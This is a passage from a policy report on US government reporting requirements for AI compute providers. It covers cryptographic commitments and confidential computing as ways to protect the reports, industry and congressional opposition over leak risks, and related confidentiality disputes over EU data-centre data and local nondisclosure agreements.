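3. In October Lab A's new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, and BIS asks to see the record.
4. BIS computes the fingerprint of the record it receives and compares it with the one on file. If the company has changed "Lab A" to "Lab B" or moved the end date by a day, the two will not match.

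This version has a serious flaw, because a thief can guess what is in the record. Excluding the description of the site's defenses, which is free text and hard to guess, a record with 50 possible customers, 100 sites, 10 chip types, 100 speeds, 365 start dates and 180 lengths has about 330 billion possible combinations. A good gaming graphics card can compute more than ten billion SHA-256 fingerprints a second, so a thief who knew the form's layout could try them all in about half a minute and see which one matched.

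Adding a long random number to the record before computing the fingerprint prevents an attacker from using the fingerprint to confirm a guess at the record. With 256 random bits, the attacker would have to try about 10^77 numbers for each guess, which is far too many. The company keeps the random number and hands it over with the record. If the company gives each field its own random number and fingerprint, BIS can ask to see the dates without learning the customer's name.

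A commitment proves that the record has not changed since the company filed the commitment, but the record could have been false from the start. The company could also claim to have lost the file or the random number, so the rule would have to punish that as severely as a false report. Until BIS asks for the record, it knows only that the company has filed something.

### Proving facts about a training run

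In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make evidence harder to fake. A device on every cable between a data center and the outside world would compute fingerprints of all the traffic, and the operator would store the traffic itself. An inspector could later pick any fingerprint and have the matching data sent to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspector. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that only fingerprints had left the building.

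Inspectors can catch cheating by checking a modest number of records at random. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one, however many records there are. This assumes that inspectors recognize a false record when they open it.

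The device does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months of work by a small engineering team. The design also depends on physical monitoring of the site. It is meant to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of a secret training run, but it would not directly stop the run itself.

Confidential computing is much closer to everyday use. A processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and signs a statement identifying the software loaded there. A customer can check the signature before sending any data. BIS could add up companies' reports in such an area, using an approved program that releases only the totals. An intruder with an administrator's password would then see encrypted files. Nobody appears to have built this for compute-provider reports.

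Hardware for confidential computing is on sale. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which Intel's technology protects the main processor and Nvidia's protects the GPUs. The system encrypts the connections between them, including those from one GPU to another, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the signatures are verified. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Both figures are for models answering questions, so they do not measure how much protection would slow a training run across 50,500 chips, which must constantly exchange data between servers.

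Work on training itself is at an earlier stage:

- *PAL\*M* (2026) sets out a framework for proving properties of large models across ordinary processors and GPUs. It uses a kind of hash function that can fingerprint a very large collection of data piece by piece, so that a developer can show which data went into a model.
- *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is designed for older GPUs that lack built-in protection. Trusted hardware rechecks samples of the work, and a regulator receives a certificate that the company followed its declared privacy method, which limits what the finished model reveals about any one person's data. The certificate comes after training and concerns privacy, so it would not replace a report of the run's size or dates.
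- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security devices that would let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights, and without showing the developer the test. Researchers have already built a prototype of the private test with existing confidential computing. It could replace part of what BIS asked for in 2024, when it wanted companies' red-team results.

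Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, uses only mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, Lab A could prove that its run stayed below 10^27 operations without giving the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to research using such proofs for confidential audits, but suggests that confidential computing in particular may suit checks on AI agreements.

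These measures have to withstand a determined opponent, who sometimes owns the data center. Cloud companies built today's protections to keep customers' data apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these protections still fall well short of resisting a government with physical access to the chips, although the gap is narrowing. An American cloud company reporting to BIS is a less dangerous opponent than a rival state cheating on a treaty, so BIS might accept weaker hardware protections than an arms-control inspector would.

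*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system based on company records and audits. Each AI company would log its computing jobs in its own database and publish only the share that went to each purpose, such as serving customers or making models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Publishing only shares gives rivals no total from which to subtract known figures, but they can still combine the shares with public estimates of capacity. If OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, published a share of 66 percent for capabilities research, a rival could estimate that this research used about 1.1 million.

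### Early notice of a training run

BIS's 2024 proposal would have given officials time to ask about a training run's security before it began. Only some of the protective designs would preserve that advance notice.

| Design | What BIS would know before Lab A's run starts on 1 June |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Everything, or nothing if the run is too small |
| Compute bands | The customer, the site and a rough size |
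| Coded names | The size, site and dates, but not the customer |
| Deletion dates | Everything |
| Records kept by the provider | Whatever the short notice includes |
| Custodian that answers questions | The answers to the questions BIS thought to ask |
| Isolated network | Everything, though fewer officials could read it |
| Fingerprint alone | That the company has filed something |
| Certificate issued after training | Nothing |

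BIS would get the strongest warning of all if chips would not start a training run until several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists and that nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if a keyholder did not respond.

How often companies file matters as much as what the reports contain. The 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports covering the next six months, so BIS would have learned of a run planned that far ahead at least three months before it started. Trade groups asked for filing once or twice a year instead. If companies filed on 15 January and 15 July with the same six-month horizon, BIS would first learn of a run starting on 16 July the day before. If they filed only in January, BIS would learn of that run after it had started, and perhaps after it had finished.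 A nine-month horizon would restore the three-month warning under twice-yearly filing, but companies would have to reveal their plans earlier, when they are less reliable.

BIS could combine several of these designs and still get early warning. For example, in January the cloud company would upload a notice that Customer 17 planned to start a run in the second quarter, with a size range and a fingerprint of the full record. If the notice raised concerns, BIS could get the customer's name from the office that holds the list and read the site's security plan at the company in the spring. A thief who copied the notices in the meantime would get coded customers, rough sizes and quarters. The scheme would still depend on companies filing, because BIS would have no fingerprint to check if a provider sent no notice.

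## How fear of leaks shaped industry opposition

The trade groups that asked BIS in 2024 for something safer than email wanted to improve the reporting rule. Other critics pointed to the same weak security and argued that the government should not collect the reports at all.

### The argument from leaks

At a House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing on 21 March 2024, published as *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the chair, South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, recalled that hackers had got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email the year before. She asked four witnesses whether the department could keep AI companies' "crown jewel secrets" away from China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said no. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said, "No, and we should not have to." Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said only that cybersecurity needed more discussion,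 in government and beyond. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said yes. The hearing shows what opponents of regulation argued, but it is weaker evidence of what cloud companies feared, because all four witnesses worked for think tanks or advocacy groups.

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. The reports would contain secrets that competitors and foreign governments want.
2. The government cannot keep those secrets.
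3. A leak would do more harm than the reports would do good.

If all three are true, the critics conclude, the government should drop the reporting duty or narrow it.

Whether the reports would contain valuable secrets depends on who files them and what they cover. John Villasenor published *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* with Brookings in 2023, about three weeks after President Biden signed the order. He warned that the government would build databases of companies' security measures and of the location and power of their clusters, and that foreign adversaries would go after them. Mace quoted his phrase for the result, a "target list". His concern is strongest for security measures and small, unmarked sites, and weakest for the largest clusters, whose locations are already public.

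The evidence that the government cannot keep secrets has grown since the hearing, when Mace could cite an email breach. Critics can now also cite the inspector general's test, which showed that BIS was not a safe place for these files in 2024. Defenders of reporting can still reply that companies lose data too, and that the inspector general tested BIS's ordinary networks, not an isolated one that BIS could build for these files.

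Villasenor advised officials to carry out the requirements on the assumption that hackers would eventually get whatever sensitive information the government stored, and to clarify what companies had to report. He did not ask the government to abandon the requirements. His advice implies that BIS should ask only for details whose theft it could tolerate.

Nobody has measured whether a leak would do more harm than the reports would do good. Mace argued that compulsory reports could scare off new developers or drive them abroad. In the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, Chilson predicted that some companies would limit their own growth to stay below the reporting threshold. This seems unlikely for the leading labs, which would have had to give up building the largest models to avoid a few hundred hours of paperwork a year, but more plausible for a smaller company just under the threshold.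 The prediction was never tested, because the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

The risk of leaks also doesn't by itself justify dropping the reporting duty. If the harm comes from how BIS stores the reports, BIS could store them differently or leave the details with the companies. Dropping the duty makes sense only if no safer arrangement would still give officials useful information.

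Thierer raised a different fear, that officials would use test results to pressure companies over their models' outputs. Only a legal limit on how the government uses the reports would guard against this, because better storage would not stop officials who are entitled to open them. Neither of the confidentiality clauses that BIS relies on contains a strong limit on use.

### What commenters asked BIS for in 2024

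On 11 October 2024, three business associations sent BIS letters about its proposed rule, and none asked BIS to withdraw it. SIIA said it supported the goals of the 2023 order, but its first concern was the time reporting would take. Based on its members' experience, it expected quarterly reports to take each company much longer than the 333 hours a year BIS had estimated.

One of the four main parts of SIIA's letter covered confidentiality. SIIA asked whether BIS would exempt the reports from FOIA, and wanted BIS to collect only records closely tied to national defense. Citing recent breaches of government-held data, it suggested that BIS might copy the portal where software suppliers attest to CISA that they develop their products securely. Hackers had gained access to a different CISA portal, used by chemical plants, that January.

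*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA) makes six recommendations, two of them about secrecy. CCIA asked BIS to describe its security protocols, including a safer way to file than email, and to state in the rule that the reports would be exempt from FOIA. BIS could not have created that exemption by itself, but it could have promised to rely on the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and wanted a company whose cluster had not changed to confirm only that it was still running. These shorter filings would save work and leave fewer sensitive documents to steal.

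The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) spent most of its letter on the work that reporting would require. It said companies would have to coordinate staff responsible for running clusters, building and testing models, forecasting customers' demand for compute and giving legal advice. The Chamber wanted reports once a year at most. In a single paragraph near the end, it called the information "highly sensitive" and asked BIS to keep it confidential, secure and exempt from FOIA.

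The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology think tank, did not mention leaks in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It agreed that collecting data on American AI would help the government understand the industry's strengths and vulnerabilities. It objected to the compute threshold because a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than a larger one. It also pointed out that volunteers sometimes build open-source models together, so it may be unclear who owns the weights and has to report.

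| Critic | Main objection | Position on confidentiality | What the critic wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Cost of quarterly reports | Explain FOIA treatment, isolate the data, collect less, avoid email | Reports once or twice a year |
| CCIA | Cost of quarterly reports | Set out security protocols, avoid email, exempt from FOIA | Reports once or twice a year, 60 days for replies |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Cost and unclear instructions | Keep reports confidential, secure and exempt from FOIA | Reports once a year |
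| Center for Data Innovation | Compute is a poor measure of risk | None | Thresholds based on performance |
| Mace, Thierer and Chilson, at the House hearing | The president lacked the authority | The government cannot protect the data | Congress to decide instead |

The business groups treated leaks as a problem for BIS to fix and the frequency of reports as the bigger problem. Not all of their requests would have reduced the risk from leaks. Annual reporting would leave fewer documents to steal than quarterly reporting, but if each report had to cover a full year of plans, a thief could learn more from each one.

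The letters may understate how much companies feared leaks. No individual cloud company signed any of the three, and an association writes what its members can agree on. Companies that need export licenses from BIS also have reasons to be polite to it. In October 2024, companies could also hope the election would settle the matter, because Trump had promised to repeal the order.

### Objections to the government's legal authority

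Those who wanted to end the reporting duty mainly made legal arguments. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department in February 2024 that the Act exists to promote production and does not let the government regulate a new technology. Chilson told the hearing that the country had no shortage of AI for the Act to remedy. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that gathering information had little to do with the Act's traditional goals of boosting production and stockpiling goods.

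BIS could reply that it was using the Act's survey power, which concerns information. Turner Lee offered a different defense at the hearing, arguing that Biden had used the Act because Congress had not legislated, so Congress could resolve the complaint by passing a law.

Representative Jay Obernolte's later work supports that reading. He challenged Raimondo over the Defense Production Act at a budget hearing in June 2024, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Two years later he co-wrote the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Evidently, his 2024 objection did not extend to every kind of compulsory report.

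### Cloud customers abroad

The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers prompted an objection that even a perfectly secure database could not resolve. A company in Frankfurt might accept an American cloud provider knowing its name and training schedule, but object to the provider passing them to the American government. It could rent from a European provider instead, and the American provider would lose the business even if nothing leaked.

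Tech Policy Press's *Cloud Wars*, published about three months after the proposal, described the customer checks, monitoring and reporting as significant new obligations for American cloud companies and their foreign partners. It recommended revising parts of the 2023 order to better fit national security goals, rather than dropping those parts. The foreign-customer problem gets worse if leaks are likely, because the Frankfurt company would also have to worry about competitors seeing its information. But even a leak-proof system would leave American providers at a disadvantage unless other governments asked for similar reports.

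### Groups that wanted more reporting

Several nonprofit groups told BIS that its 2024 proposal asked for too little. In Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, which works on reducing large-scale risks from technology, asked BIS to require these additions:

- a notice within one week whenever a model develops a dangerous ability that its developer did not expect;
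- the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies might discard, and anonymous profiles of the testers;
- a registry of every large group of advanced chips in the United States, down to the individual GPUs;
- reports from chipmakers on large purchases, and identity checks on American customers who rent a lot of computing power.

These requests counter the claim that the reports would do little good. A quarterly report can come up to three months after a sudden advance, and an average of test results can hide the one attempt that produced instructions for a biological weapon. Chip sales records would also let BIS check cloud companies' reports, because a company that failed to report a cluster would have to explain where its chips had gone.

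Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, wanted notice within five days of major advances that posed imminent security risks. It also proposed quarterly interviews with developers' employees, a protected channel for employees to tell BIS that their company's reports were misleading, and company forecasts of when their own or rivals' models would gain abilities such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed that BIS share safety-critical information with other organizations and perhaps act as a clearing house for it.

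Nearly every proposed addition would make a leak more damaging. The chip registry would be the national map of clusters that a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal. A lab's forecast of its next breakthrough would be more useful to a rival than the cluster's speed. Each organization that received a copy from BIS would be another possible source of a leak, though IAPS proposed clear criteria for what BIS could share and with whom, which would limit the spread. The employee channel would also need secrecy, to protect whistleblowers from their own companies. Palisade suggested an email address at BIS for this channel, so its users would have faced the risk that SIIA wanted BIS to avoid.

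### The reasons given for dropping the rules

President Trump did not cite leaks as a reason for revoking the 2023 order. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he rescinded earlier executive actions that he considered overly cautious, and his administration wrote in its AI plan that regulation must not stifle innovation. Those reasons would have applied however secure BIS's networks were. Fear of leaks may still have helped turn Republicans against the order, since it was one of several complaints raised in Congress ten months earlier.

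A draft of the 2026 order on AI models and cybersecurity would have given the government 90 days to review new models. President Trump nearly signed it in May but pulled it over concerns that the wait would hurt American labs competing with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. CyberScoop reported that industry members and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, had lobbied against the draft as too burdensome. Sacks secured a shorter 30-day window and a voluntary framework, although others had pushed to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

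The draft also included reporting requirements for developers of powerful models, similar to those in the 2023 order. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reported that the White House softened them to avoid what industry allies saw as regulation. The signed order made confidentiality terms a condition of the government's access to models, and these terms do not seem to have been a reason for cutting that access.

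Companies' behavior also suggests that they will trust the government with some secrets. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. An unreleased model is at least as valuable as the dates of a training run. But companies negotiated these agreements and can presumably withdraw from them, and they would have no such control over compulsory reports.

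### The cryptocurrency-mining survey

Confidentiality played a larger part in a lawsuit over electricity use. On 24 January 2024, Joseph DeCarolis, head of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, asked the White House budget office for emergency permission to demand monthly data from cryptocurrency miners. These companies run warehouses of specialized computers to earn bitcoin and similar currencies. The budget office agreed, and the EIA told 82 companies to answer a mandatory survey without first inviting public comment. Two days after his request, BIS sent its own mandatory survey to AI developers.

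Riot Platforms, a large Texas bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February. According to Earthjustice's *Texas bitcoin miners don't have to report energy usage*, they said that handing over proprietary information would irreparably harm them and that the agency had no lawful authority to collect it. The claim of irreparable harm mattered because judges issue emergency orders mainly to prevent damage that money cannot repair later, and a court cannot undo the disclosure of a secret.

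The judge granted a temporary restraining order. On 1 March the government settled on terms that Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) called very favorable to the miners. The agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had already collected, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*. To try again, it would have to publish a notice and take comments first.

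The agency lost mainly because it had used emergency approval to skip the normal process. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al*, federal law allows emergency approval only if the normal process would be likely to cause public harm, which the plaintiffs said the agency had not shown. They also accused the agency of bowing to political pressure, Rowe (2024) reported in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*. The plaintiffs' law firm, Gray Reed, complained that the government had collected "proprietary and sensitive information" while singling out one industry for political reasons. The miners used the threat to their confidential data to show the judge an urgent injury, but their legal objections were to the procedure and the agency's authority. No court decided whether the agency could have kept their data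 safe.

BIS avoided part of this problem in September 2024 by inviting comments on its permanent rule. The miners also won the destruction of answers they had already given, which AI companies did not get when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. A cloud company negotiating over a future reporting rule could ask for a promise that its answers will be destroyed if a court or a new president cancels the rule.

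### Secrecy in the EU's data-center database

Technology companies got the EU to keep the energy figures for individual data centers secret, though it still collects them. A 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-center operators to report figures such as electricity and water consumption. The directive already exempted trade secrets from publication. According to Covington's *The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and Its Impact on Datacentres* (2025), a later regulation required the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual data centers confidential.

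*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the wording of that clause. In December 2023 the European Commission circulated a draft saying that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed the same new article, which would classify all data on individual sites as confidential and block freedom-of-information requests for it. The Commission's final text in March contained the article almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows the proposal and the final text side by side.

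The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. According to their sources, it reasoned internally that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures. The argument is serious because a government that cannot inspect every site depends on companies' cooperation. But even with confidentiality, only about 770 data centers, 36 percent of those that should have reported, had done so, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable. Compliance might have been worse if the figures had been public, but nobody has tested that.

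The figures are much less revealing than a compute-provider report. A building that draws 60 megawatts at full load and uses 130 gigawatt-hours in a year has run for the equivalent of about 90 days at full load. A rival could estimate how busy the building was, but not in which months or whose model it was training. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. That approach would let residents see a site's water use while protecting a tenant's name.

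In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the secrecy clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was revising the regulation but had signaled that it would keep the clause largely intact. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes journalists' information requests in all 27 member states. After what the journalists called stonewalling, Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint in September with the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public access to environmental information. The committee planned to decide in November whether to admit the complaint, according to the Greek news site Dnews, citing Politico.

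The Commission has proposed efficiency labels as a compromise. From August 2027, they would grade each data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment from A to G for energy and water efficiency, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026). Lighthouse Reports objects in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that these grades are based on ratios. A large site could earn an A while using more water than the rest of its town, and the label would not show how much. Reporting compute in bands has the same weakness, since bands hide the exact figure from members of the public who may need it as well as from thieves.

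### The fight over nondisclosure agreements

In the United States, secrecy about data centers has become a political issue. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements while they choose a site, so residents may first hear of a project after officials have agreed to it and negotiated tax breaks. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reported that voters in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona elected candidates in November 2026 who had promised to pause, limit or attach conditions to data-center growth. At least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or restrictions. Part of the anger came from the nondisclosure agreements. A Gulf States Newsroom investigation in March had found that dozens of elected officials in Louisiana had signed them.

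Some of the largest builders have pledged to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Microsoft did so in March, after five Wisconsin communities had signed them, and Amazon followed in October. OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the midterm elections but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. The pledges do not always cover agreements signed by partners or contractors, and an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two that its partners signed with a state agency.

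Stacie McDonald, who helps developers talk to residents, told Saxena that developers want to keep possible tenants, financing terms and engineering plans private at the early stage. These resemble the customer and security details in a compute-provider report. But McDonald admitted that construction workers soon tell the whole town about a project, which she called the "worst kept secret ever". Residents mostly ask about water, electricity, generators and noise, and developers can answer those questions without naming the company training a model there.

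A reporting law that made everything about a cluster confidential would therefore invite the same complaint. It would also let developers cite federal law as a reason not to answer local questions. Congress could avoid this by protecting only the government's copy of the report and leaving local permits and utility records under their usual rules.

### Reactions since November 2026

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on BIS's new export rule, so most of the industry's formal response is still to come. Law firms' early advice concentrates on licenses and customer checks. Katten told data-center owners and their lenders to look first for customers with Chinese owners, because existing contracts may need a license within 90 days. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some chip designers, including Israeli ones that lack BIS's approval. Neither firm's main advice covers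 what would happen if the reports leaked from BIS.

Secrecy causes a practical problem for data centers in Southeast Asia. Most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to the analyst Royce Tan in The Jakarta Post, and Malaysia's investment ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the American rule makes suppliers ask for customer checks. An operator whose contract forbids disclosure may therefore have to renegotiate it to keep receiving chips. Tan expects the new regulations to delay some projects without reducing long-term demand for data centers.

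Some leaders of AI companies now go further than the trade groups did in 2024. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. An evaluator inside a lab would learn far more than BIS could from a quarterly notice, although much of that information could stay on the lab's systems. Amodei evidently considers the risk of exposure worth taking if the same rules bind Anthropic's competitors.

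A cloud company might see the bargain differently, because it would be reporting on its customers and would gain little from slowing the race between labs. Smaller developers might also object. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A start-up could agree and also have its own reason to worry about leaks, since its customers, site and plans are the least likely to be public already.
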